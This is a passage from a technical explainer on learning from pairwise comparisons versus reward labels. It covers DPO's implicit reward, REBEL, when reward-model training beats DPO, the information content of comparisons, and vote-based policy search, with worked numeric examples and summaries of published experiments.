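Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, but it depends only on the prompt, so the first term is the same for both answers in a comparison, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. The term cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy they are training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$. What is left of the reward is the *implicit reward*

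$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

and the loss for fitting a reward model becomes a loss for fitting a policy:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The implicit reward can represent any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$, one of the harmless constants $c(x)$, puts any reward function into this form. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each of the three egg answers probability 1/3, $\log Z$ is 1.31, so rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become implicit rewards of 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31.

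Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so the implicit rewards are both 0 and the loss on a comparison that A won against B is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. At the best policy (67%, 24% and 9%), A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1, and the loss is 0.31 if A wins and 1.31 if B wins. Since A wins 73% of the time, the average loss is 0.58. Increasing the gap to 3 would reduce the loss on A's wins to 0.05 but raise the average to 0.86.

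Training finds the right gap because of how the gradient weights each comparison. Each comparison raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight equal to $\beta$ times the probability of the opposite result under the implicit rewards. At a gap of 1, each win for A has weight $0.27\beta$ and each win for B has weight $0.73\beta$. A wins 73% of the time and B 27%, so their effects balance. Without the weights, A's more frequent wins would keep widening the gap indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted version and found that it could make the language model degenerate.

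DPO uses premise 2 in the same place as the reward model does, and $Z(x)$ cancels because of premise 3. DPO is more vulnerable if premise 4 fails. If raters compare only A and B, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% has the same loss as one that gives them 7%, 3% and 90%, even though the second policy nearly always gives the wrong cooking time. Reinforcement learning on a reward model computes the KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so it would penalise such a large move towards C.

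*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) applies the same substitution to tasks with many steps. Reinforcement learning algorithms for such tasks often learn a *Q-function*, which gives the expected total reward after taking an action in a state. The reward of a step is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state, so the Q-function can replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry model. With only one step, this becomes DPO. With many steps, though, the constant is no longer harmless, because adding it to every reward raises the Q-values, and they may keep rising during training without settling. Hejna and Sadigh penalise large implied rewards to prevent this.

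An and colleagues use no reward function, even an implicit one. They measure how far the policy's actions are from the actions in each clip and train the policy to be closer to the preferred clip. On robot tasks with many joints, this beat methods trained on the true reward labels. The datasets for these tasks include human demonstrations, and at least one of the tasks gives rewards only rarely, so staying close to good examples is probably a strong strategy there whether the policy learns from comparisons or labels. The result therefore doesn't show that comparisons contain more information than labels.

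### One update for labels or comparisons

REBEL makes it easier to see what changes when comparisons replace labels, because the rest of the algorithm can stay the same. At each iteration the current policy $\pi_t$ writes pairs of answers, and the next policy is the one that minimises the squared error

$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)} - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

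This is the DPO substitution with the current policy as the reference. $Z(x)$ cancels because the two answers share a prompt. If three answers have labels of 2, 1 and 0, $\beta = 1$, and the starting policy gives each a probability of one third, a perfect fit again gives 67%, 24% and 9%.

Gao and colleagues use raw comparisons by replacing an answer's reward with its win rate against the current policy, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A wins 70% of the time against an answer sampled from the starting policy, B 50% and C 30%, counting a comparison with the same answer as half a win. The rescaled values are 0.41, 0 and −0.41, and one update gives A, B and C probabilities of 47%, 32% and 21%. The policy moves in the same direction as it does with the original rewards, but less far. After many iterations, both methods would give A almost every time, because the reference moves with the policy.

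The win-rate version needs neither a known link nor a reward function, and it works even if preferences are cyclic. But it optimises for answers that win often, which is a different goal from high average reward, as the backtracking example showed.

Gao and colleagues' experiments also give some idea of how much it helps to know the size of the gaps. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and scored the summaries with a reward model. REBEL used the difference between two summaries' scores, while an iterative version of DPO used only which summary scored higher. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' summaries with ones written by people.

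| Method | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original comparisons | 42.7% | 53.7% |
| Iterative DPO (winner only) | 47.2% | 63.1% |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| REBEL (difference in scores) | 55.1% | 70.2% |

REBEL's lead of seven or eight points over iterative DPO is some evidence that the reward gaps matter, although the two methods also have different loss functions. The reward model's choices, like any perfect rater's, show only which answer scores higher, not by how much, even though the model had learned the gaps from noisy human comparisons. In a later test on Llama-3-8B, where both methods trained on the same pairs of answers, REBEL's lead was smaller. It scored 48.3% against 44.9% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general helpfulness, after correcting for length, and had almost no lead on two other chat benchmarks.

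### When the two routes agree

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy network can represent $\pi^*$, and the reward-model route assumes that the reward model can represent $r$. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when either assumption fails, even with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

The egg example can show all four cases. Suppose answer C now recommends microwaving the egg in its shell, which can make it explode, and C has a reward of −8. A and B still have rewards of 2 and 1, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third. A weak network cannot distinguish B from C, so a weak reward model must give them the same score and a weak policy must give them the same probability. The table shows how often each route would produce each answer.

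| | Strong policy | Weak policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong reward model** | Both routes: 73%, 27%, 0% | Reward model: 99%, 0.4%, 0.4%. DPO: 76%, 12%, 12% |
| **Weak reward model** | Reward model: 76%, 12%, 12%. DPO: 73%, 27%, 0% | Both routes: 76%, 12%, 12% |

If only the policy is weak, the reward-model route does much better. The reward model gives B and C an average reward of −3.5, so the policy trained on it avoids both. DPO uses only how often A is preferred, which is 73% of the time over B and practically always over C. The average, 87%, corresponds to a reward gap of less than 2 points. A choice probability can't go above 100%, so a dreadful answer looks little worse than a bad one. If only the reward model is weak, it underestimates the gap in the same way and passes the error on to the policy, while DPO finds the best policy.

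Shi and colleagues prove the general versions. The two routes perform equally well when both networks can express the truth. If only the reward model can, the reward-model route is at least as good as DPO, and if only the policy can, DPO is at least as good. If neither can, the routes perform equally well when the two networks can express exactly the same rewards, as in the table. Otherwise either route can perform better, depending on whether the reward model or the implicit reward is closer to the truth.

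They also consider online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the policy's own answers as it trains. It can beat both routes when the reward model and the policy are equally limited. But they give an example with a perfect reward model and a weak policy where even choosing the new pairs carefully doesn't help, because more comparisons can't make up for the policy's lack of capacity.

Their experiments used GPT-2 Large and prompts about safety, with an existing harmlessness classifier serving as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by freezing everything but its last block and output layer. As the theory predicts, the reward-model route beat online DPO when only the policy was weak and lost when only the reward model was weak. It also lost when both were weak, which they attribute to a particularly weak reward model. The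 "strong" reward model was the classifier itself, so these tests show what happens with a perfect reward model but not how close a real one comes to it.

### Why the longer route often wins

By this account DPO should win about as often as it loses. But in most published comparisons, methods that train a reward model and use it to score the policy's own answers do better. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that both approaches give the same policy for any dataset, however small, if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and the optimisation is exact. With a reference policy, the result also requires that the policy can express the solution. A reward model contains no information beyond the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling more answers from the policy produces no new human judgements.

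To isolate the cause, the researchers trained Pythia models on the Reddit summarisation task, using the same starting model, comparisons and DPO optimiser for both routes. For the reward-model route, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, this route led by 10 to 12 points whether training used all the comparisons or only a fraction. A round of this training also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same comparisons.

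Several explanations did not survive their tests:

- **More training.** Both routes took the same number of gradient steps.
- **More samples.** Adding posts until the reward-model route had nearly three times as much training data barely changed the result.
- **More varied data.** When all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries, the extra round of training still improved the DPO policy.
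- **A better KL penalty.** Both routes used the same one. Swamy and colleagues accept that DPO's difficulty with answers missing from the data contributes to the gap in general, but earlier attempts to fix it did not remove the whole gap.

They did find that the reward model predicted held-out human choices better than the implicit reward of a DPO policy, although both started from the same network and were trained on the same data. Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so they can learn a simple reward function from fewer comparisons than they would need to learn the policy directly. Reinforcement learning then handles the harder task of finding a policy that scores well, which takes computation but no more human judgements.

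The policy's task is harder because it writes one token at a time. A reward model scores a finished answer. A policy has to choose each token according to how well the answer is likely to turn out, which depends on everything that might follow. Shi and colleagues write this as a recursion. For the last token, the quantity that the policy must learn is simply the reward. For every earlier token it is

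$$q^*(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{q^*(s)/\beta}\big]$$

where $s$ is the next token. Even if the reward is simple, $q^*$ can be complicated, because it mixes the reward with the habits of the reference policy.

They prove this for an artificial task in which an answer has only two tokens. Only $k$ of the first token's $d$ features affect the reward. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, so its squared error after $n$ comparisons can be as low as order $k \log d / n$. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, because the value of what comes next makes all $d$ features matter. With 1,000 features of which 10 affect the reward, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

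The practical advantage is probably smaller. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which a fine-tuned reward model used 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, that would reduce the factor of 14 to between 2 and 3.5. Achieving the low error also requires finding the best set of $k$ features, which can take an enormous search. For a faster estimator they prove only an error of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. DPO's lower bound of $d/n$ applies once $n$ is at least about $d^2$, where it is smaller than the faster estimator's error, so the theorem shows no advantage for that estimator. In their experiment, however, which used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of the quality or safety of answers, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data was scarce.

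Swamy and colleagues tested their explanation in other ways. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out the best summary nearly as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly easy. They then tried tasks where judging should be as hard as writing, since the reward-model route should lose its advantage there. When the task was to summarise each post in two words, the advantage shrank to about one point. It disappeared when the reward was overlap with a particular human-written summary, which nobody can judge without knowing that summary.

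Both results fit the prediction, but the second also has a simpler explanation. A reward model without access to the human summary can't score new answers well, and training on inaccurate scores wouldn't help under any theory.

The two papers also disagree about what more data would do. Enough comparisons should eventually close the gap if the reward model does better only because it learns faster, but not if the policy network is too weak to express the best policy. The steady gap of 10 to 12 points in the summarisation experiments fits either account, since Swamy and colleagues think closing it would take far more comparisons than the dataset contains.

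Whichever is right, the gap complicates any test of whether comparisons can replace labels. If a developer trains one policy on labels with reinforcement learning and another on comparisons with DPO, and the first scores ten points higher, the algorithm could account for the whole difference.

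## What the swap costs when both signals come from one function

If one reward function produces both the labels and the comparisons, and developers know the link between them, the remaining requirement is premise 4, which is that there are enough comparisons of the right pairs. The number needed depends on how far apart the two outputs in each pair are, and on whether the pairs include the kinds of output that the policy will later produce.

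### How much one comparison reveals

A comparison has two possible results, so it conveys at most one bit of information. An exact label can convey far more. For example, the length of a delivery route, given to six digits, can convey about 20 bits.

A comparison conveys less than one bit when its result is predictable. Once a developer knows roughly how far apart two answers are in reward, another comparison can add no more information than the remaining uncertainty about which will win. That is about half a bit at a reward gap of 2, and less than a thousandth of a bit at a gap of 10, because the worse answer then wins only once in 22,000 comparisons.

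The slope of the link function determines how many comparisons it takes to measure a gap. For the logistic link, the slope at gap $t$ is $\sigma'(t) = \sigma(t)(1-\sigma(t))$. Suppose raters compare the same pair $n$ times and the better answer wins with probability $p$. Its observed share of wins will typically be off by $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and dividing by the slope converts this into an error in the gap. Measuring the gap to within $g$ therefore takes about

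$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma'(t)^2\, g^2}$$

comparisons. Since $p(1-p)$ is never more than 1/4, $1/(4\sigma'(t)^2 g^2)$ comparisons are always enough. This is the same inverse-square dependence on the slope as in the bound for the Preference-to-Reward interface: halving the slope quadruples the bound. The table uses $g = 0.5$.

| Reward gap | Better answer wins | Slope | Inverse-square bound | Comparisons needed |
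|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 91 | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 490 million | 88,000 |

The bound overstates the number of comparisons needed when the link is logistic. When one answer nearly always wins, the link is flat, but the share of wins also varies very little. The variance of each comparison, $p(1-p)$, equals the slope of the link, so the number needed grows only with the inverse of the slope. One pair still needs a lot of comparisons. If the developer has four more answers spaced evenly between the two, measuring the five gaps of 2 and adding them up takes far fewer, about 950 in total for the same precision.

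A large reward gap often doesn't need to be estimated precisely. With two answers, $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives both equal probability, the best policy gives the worse answer less than 0.01% of the probability whether the gap is 9.5 or 10.5. The size of the gap matters more if the policy has to choose an option that might produce the bad answer, as with the unreliable recipe website, or if its network cannot distinguish the bad answer from a tolerable one, as in the case Shi and colleagues analyse.

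Developers can also choose which pairs to send to raters. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this as a problem of experimental design. Human judgements cost much more than generating extra answers, so the developer looks for the distribution over candidate pairs that gives the best DPO policy for a fixed number of judgements. Christiano and colleagues used a simpler rule and chose the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, but in some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

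### The cost in tasks with many steps

In theory, replacing labels with comparisons need not change how the amount of data grows with the difficulty of a task. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study episodes of $H$ steps where the learner sees one number at the end. Ignoring logarithms, their algorithm finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in at most about

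$$\frac{C\, d\, H^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. Here $d$ measures the complexity of the functions that the algorithm has to learn, and $C$ measures how varied the situations are that different policies reach. They then replace the number with a Bradley–Terry comparison between the episode and one from a fixed reference policy. The bound has the same order, with an extra constant that depends on how steep the link is.

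That constant could be large or small. The paper scales rewards so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1, which means two episodes differ by at most 1. With the ordinary logistic link, the slope is at least 0.197 across those gaps, so comparisons stay informative. If raters were ten times more sensitive to reward, the slope at a gap of 1 would be only 0.00045.

Going from a label at every step to one label per episode can greatly increase the number of episodes needed. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which this number grows with $d^2$ if the learner sees a reward at each step, but exponentially with $d$ if it sees only the total. Comparisons of whole episodes have the same weakness, because they depend only on the totals. A team that replaced step-by-step labels with comparisons of finished episodes might therefore blame the comparisons for a loss that episode-level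 labels would also have caused. Language models usually get one judgement per answer, whether the feedback is a label or a comparison.

Exploration is another difficulty that comparisons share with reward labels. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a policy's *coverage coefficient* as the largest ratio, over all answers, of its probability to the reference policy's. In the egg example, the best policy raises answer A from 33% to 67%, so the coefficient is 2. If the reference policy writes a correct proof once in a million attempts and the best policy nearly always does, the coefficient is about a million. They cite a result that online DPO can need at least on the order of this many judgements, or $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$ if that is smaller, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. The method has to sample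 a good answer by chance. Until it does, reward labels don't help either, because two wrong proofs that both score 0 give no more guidance than a tie.

### Experiments with a known reward

Researchers can directly measure how the swap affects performance by taking a task with a known reward and generating the comparisons from it. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues did this with eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, using a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, and training with 1,400 did slightly better. On Atari, training with 3,300 comparisons matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong, but in Space Invaders and Breakout, training with comparisons never matched it.

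Ordinary reinforcement learning receives a reward at every step, so these runs differ in the amount of feedback as well as its form. Christiano and colleagues also ran a fairer test, keeping the reward model but fitting it to each clip's true total reward by least squares. Comparisons worked much better than these labels on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently better on Atari.

The researchers attribute the robotics result to the wide variation in the scale of the rewards. Suppose three clips have rewards of 1, 2 and 1,000. Predicting 990 for the last clip adds 100 to the squared error, while predicting 2 for the first and 1 for the second adds only 2. Training then mostly reduces the error on the outlier, and the model may never learn which of the two ordinary clips is better. In a comparison, getting those two the wrong way round counts as a full mistake, so replacing labels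 with comparisons is in effect an extreme way of rescaling them. On Atari, the researchers had already clipped the rewards, which left little more than their sign, so outliers could not cause this problem.

#### Route planning

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* that comparisons can also help late in training. They studied problems such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, where a computer can calculate the reward exactly. They trained existing neural networks for these problems either on route lengths, with variants of the REINFORCE algorithm, or on which of two sampled routes was shorter.

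For the POMO method with 100 cities, training on tour lengths gave tours 0.15% longer than the best solver's, and training on comparisons gave tours 0.07% longer. For deliveries to 100 customers by vehicles of limited capacity, the excesses were 1.76% and 1.37% respectively. Training on comparisons also took only about 80 passes to match what training on lengths achieved in 200. Lengths did better in some cases, such as an older network with only 20 cities, where they gave an excess of 0.28% and comparisons gave 0.33%.

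REINFORCE changes a route's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below a baseline. Two sampled routes might differ in length by 10% early in training and by 0.1% later, which makes the later updates 100 times smaller. With comparisons, the size of the update depends on how strongly the policy already favours the shorter route, so it doesn't shrink just because the routes have become similar. Scale probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, though, because comparisons also did better by 0.06% to 0.15% with Pointerformer, which already normalises its rewards. Pan and colleagues derive their loss from an objective that favours varied routes, and their policies did explore more.

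Discarding the reward gaps does little harm when the goal is a single best route, but it can make the policy worse at estimating how bad the other choices are. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*) tested the same approach on problems where the solver must also decide what to include. In the orienteering problem, for example, a traveller with a limited travel budget chooses which stops to visit and collects a prize at each. They trained networks on problems with 100 stops, then tested them on larger ones without further training. The table shows how far the total prize fell short of that found by Compass, a conventional solver. A negative number means the network did better.

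| Stops | Labels (POMO) | Comparisons | Comparisons weighted by reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.05% | −0.38% | −0.46% |
| 500 | 19.8% | 56.0% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 64.4% | 13.9% |
| 2,000 | 40.4% | 70.6% | 19.3% |

Comparisons outperformed labels on problems with 100 stops, the training size, but did far worse on everything larger. A developer who tested only at the training size would have concluded that the swap had no drawback. The training curves hint at the problem. With plain comparisons, the best route in each sampled batch was about as good as with the weighted method, but the average route quality was erratic.

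The weighted method gives each pair a weight of $1 + \lambda\Delta/\bar\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the pair's reward gap and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap in the batch. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the setting used for orienteering, a near-tie has a weight of about 1 and a pair with four times the average gap has a weight of 3. These weights may not account for all of the improvement, because the version in the table also has a term that discourages the policy from separating any pair too strongly. The weighted method did slightly worse on a prize-collecting problem with random prizes and 500 stops, where its costs were 27.7% above the best result, compared with 27.4% without weighting.

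#### Language models

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. To train on reward labels, they used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes each one more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. To train on comparisons, they used online DPO, with new pairs at every step. Both methods got their rewards from the same source.

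On maths problems, a program gave each answer a 1 if it was correct and a 0 otherwise. Online DPO paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. The resulting model solved 58.7% of Math500 benchmark problems, compared with 58.1% for GRPO and 47.4% for the original model, with standard errors of over a point. The similar scores for online DPO and GRPO are roughly what one would expect, because with only two possible rewards, every correct answer beats every incorrect one by the same amount, so a comparison loses no information about the size of the gap.

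For open-ended requests, a reward model scored the answers. GRPO used the scores, while online DPO used only the best and worst answers to each prompt and so discarded the size of the gap between them. The results were split. Online DPO led by 83.1% to 75.2% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge, and GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. REBEL's lead over iterative DPO in summarisation is better evidence that score gaps are useful for training language models.

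The source of the answers made a much bigger difference. Offline DPO, which trained on answers generated before training began, scored only 53.7% on Math500, 53.2% on AlpacaEval and 38.2 on Arena-Hard. But in the maths task, updating the model that generated the answers once every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step.

### Rare outputs and chance errors

If raters see an output only once or twice, its apparent quality depends on luck. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons of egg answers A and B, but only one comparison of A with C, which gives the wrong cooking time. C has a 12% chance of winning. If it wins, nothing else in the data contradicts the result, and DPO will keep raising C's probability relative to A's. An exact reward label for C would have prevented this error, so this is a disadvantage of switching to comparisons, although a noisy label could also mislead.

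Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) prove in *Sail into the Headwind* that this can happen even if the dataset covers the best output well. Their example has three outputs with rewards between 0 and 1. With a probability of at least 10%, the trained policy's average reward is more than 0.15 below the best that the policy class allows. The 10% is the probability that a pair appears exactly once (about 37% when one appearance is expected) and the worse output then wins (27% at a reward gap of 1). The result holds for DPO and several variants, however large the dataset, because a bigger dataset can still contain pairs that appear only once.

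The opposite mistake can also occur when a good output that raters rarely see loses by chance, and training then makes a good initial model worse. In a second example from Rashidinejad and Tian, the initial policy is already the best available, and training lowers its reward by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. A KL penalty does not reliably prevent either error, because the initial model's tendencies don't indicate which comparisons are trustworthy. Their method gives less weight to poorly covered outputs and gradually softens preference labels that look unreliable. It beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2.0.

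More comparisons reduce chance errors, but with steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treated a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward. They used it to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then picked the answer that a small model scored highest out of up to 8,192 candidates, and measured its true reward. The largest gain they could achieve grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The pattern persisted when they added Bradley–Terry noise, which reversed a third of the labels.

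Their proof suggests that labels would face nearly the same limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and on average a developer can do no better than find the best of them. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the expected reward of the best of $m$ answers grows only as $\sqrt{\log m}$, which also limits what exact labels for $M$ answers can achieve. With well-chosen pairs and a large $M$, comparisons achieve at least about 70% of the limit, even when they are noisy.

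The theory also implies that the KL divergence the developer allows between the policy and the reference should grow with $\log M$. Allowing less wastes some of the data, and allowing more lets the policy exploit errors in the reward model.

### Features that merely accompany reward

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove some errors. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons built from the true reward. The models predicted new comparisons well, but policies trained with these models mostly failed.

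| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding clips, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. Moving it backwards towards the face was therefore associated with higher reward, and the reward model learned to reward that movement instead of closeness to the mouth. The trained policy moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast movement coincided with slightly higher reward in the data, so the policy folded the robot's arm and spun it. The learned rewards were higher for these failures than for successful behaviour, which rules out poor optimisation as the cause.

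The problem did not show up in accuracy on new comparisons, which was high because those comparisons came from the same kinds of clip. When Tien and colleagues added Bradley–Terry noise to the judgements, accuracy stayed high but the policies performed much worse. Any information the noise gave about the size of the reward gaps did not make up for the harm it did.

Labels in a fixed dataset would probably have led to similar mistakes, since a reward model fitted to the scores of the same clips would learn from the same coincidences. The policies that succeeded received the true reward for whatever they tried, so a robot that moved the spoon behind the patient's head got a low reward straight away. New comparisons during training can provide some of the same correction. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to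 avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies.

True rewards can also depend on things the reward model cannot observe. In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the position of the food. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, because its reward fell when it spilled food, even though it could not observe the spill. With a reward model trained on comparisons, the success rate was 97% when the model's input included the food's position and 4% when it did not. Without it, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way.

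## When the rule from reward to choice is not the assumed one

In the experiments with a known reward, the researchers also chose the rule that turned rewards into comparisons. Real raters follow their own rules, and premise 2 requires the developer to know them. Suppose raters follow the logistic link but misclick 10% of the time. A developer who fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model will estimate a reward gap of 1 as 0.78, a gap of 4 as 2.05 and a gap of 10 as 2.20, because raters never choose the better answer more than 90% of the time. Changing $\beta$ can't correct this, since large gaps shrink much more than small ones. Reward labels avoid the problem because they give the reward directly, without a link function.

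### Learning from votes alone

Wang and colleagues' counterexamples show that when the link is unknown, comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined. A developer can still try to improve a policy a little at a time, and for that it may be enough to know which of two policies is better. Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO*, turn this idea into an algorithm that never estimates a reward. Each update works as follows:

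1. Draw a random direction $v$ and move the policy's weights a short distance $\mu$ along it. This gives a trial policy.
2. Run both policies and collect $N$ pairs of batches. Each batch contains $D$ episodes from one policy.
3. Ask a judge which batch in each pair is better.
4. If the trial policy wins most of the pairs, move the weights along $v$. If it loses, move them the opposite way.

The judge must be more likely to choose the batch with the higher average reward, and that probability must increase as the difference in average reward grows. The curve relating the difference to the probability can be any smooth, symmetric curve that isn't flat where the difference is zero.

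For a short step $\mu v$, the change in average reward is approximately $\mu$ times the inner product of $v$ with the gradient, so its sign shows whether moving along $v$ increases the reward. A single random direction is a poor approximation to the gradient direction, which is the direction of steepest improvement, but the components perpendicular to the gradient cancel over many updates, and the average step points along the gradient.

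Zhang and Ying prove a bound on the size of the gradient that remains after $T$ updates. With the best choice of $\mu$, and ignoring logarithms, it is at most on the order of

$$\sqrt{d}\left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right)$$

$d$ is the number of weights in the policy and $H$ is the length of an episode. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the first term. The middle term comes from chance errors in the votes, and halving it takes 16 times as many pairs per update, or judges whose link function is four times as steep at zero. The quantity $\varepsilon_D$ is the difference in average reward below which the expected vote can favour the worse policy. Larger batches reduce it, but more updates or votes do not.

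A small gradient only means that no small change to the weights would help much, so the policy may still be far from the best one. The factor $\sqrt d$ looks discouraging for language models, which have billions of weights. Zhang and Ying argue that fine-tuning usually needs changes in far fewer directions than there are weights, and that similar random-direction methods have worked on language models.

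They tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, with either a logistic link or a linear one, where the chance of winning rises in a straight line with the gap until it reaches 100%. The other methods assumed a logistic link throughout. The most useful comparison is with ZPG, an earlier algorithm by the same researchers. It also perturbs the weights at random, but it converts the share of votes into a reward gap and uses that gap to scale its step. The table gives the average return of the final policy.

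| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When the link was logistic, as ZPG assumes, ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO because it had more information. When the link was linear, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. ZPG's steps still pointed in the right direction, because both links put the better policy above 50%, but their sizes were wrong. For example, vote shares of 60% and 95% imply reward gaps in a ratio of 1 to 4.5 under the linear link and 1 to 7.3 under the logistic link.

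The linear judges were also less sensitive to small gaps, by a third on HalfCheetah and a fifth on Hopper, so noisier judgements may explain some of the losses. Online DPO and the reward model did badly even with the correct link, so their scores mostly reflect something other than the mismatch. Each update used only one pair of episodes, but 101 simulated judges compared that pair. A thousand updates therefore took 101,000 judgements, which would be a lot to ask of people.

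### Winning more often and scoring higher

Suppose a trial policy's answers are better than the current policy's by 1 point on 60% of prompts and worse by 5 points on the other 40%. This could happen if its answers are shorter, which readers usually like, but sometimes leave out an important warning. Its average reward is 1.4 points lower, but a judge who always picks the better answer will vote for it 60% of the time, so Sign-SZPO will tend to move towards it.

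Noise in the judge's choices can prevent this mistake. Under the standard logistic link, the judge is often wrong about the 1-point wins but almost never about the 5-point losses, so the trial policy wins only 44% of the votes. If the judge were twice as sensitive to reward, that share would rise to 53%, and the vote would favour the trial policy despite its lower average reward. With a linear link, the vote always favours the policy with the higher average, provided that no reward gap is large enough to make the choice certain. More sensitive judges therefore reduce the number of votes that go wrong by chance, but they can make the expected vote favour the worse policy.

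Adding judges can cause the same problem, depending on how one counts the votes. If 101 logistic judges look at every pair and all their votes are pooled, the trial policy gets 44% of the votes and loses. If the judges first settle each pair by majority, they behave like one very sensitive judge, and the trial policy wins 60% of the pairs. With only one pair per update, as in the robot experiments, the algorithm uses the majority method. Zhang and Ying think this did no harm there because those robots' movements involve little chance.

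In their own example, by contrast, the better policy loses. One policy always earns 1 point. The other earns 2 points with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise takes a gamble that yields 5 points a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise. The second policy averages $1 + \varepsilon$ points, so it is better on average whenever $\varepsilon > 0$. But a perfect judge prefers it in only a share $0.2 + 0.8\varepsilon$ of comparisons, which is less than half unless $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.375. With a logistic judge, this threshold falls to 0.277. The backtracking strategy, which gained points overall while losing nine comparisons in ten, fails for the same reason.

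Larger batches help because the judge then compares averages. In the 60/40 example, a perfect judge who sees the answers to two prompts at once will prefer the trial policy only 36% of the time, since a single 5-point loss outweighs a 1-point win. With ten prompts, this falls to 5%. But the judge must be able to add up the merits of all the answers in a batch, and Zhang and Ying doubt that people can do this accurately when batches are large.

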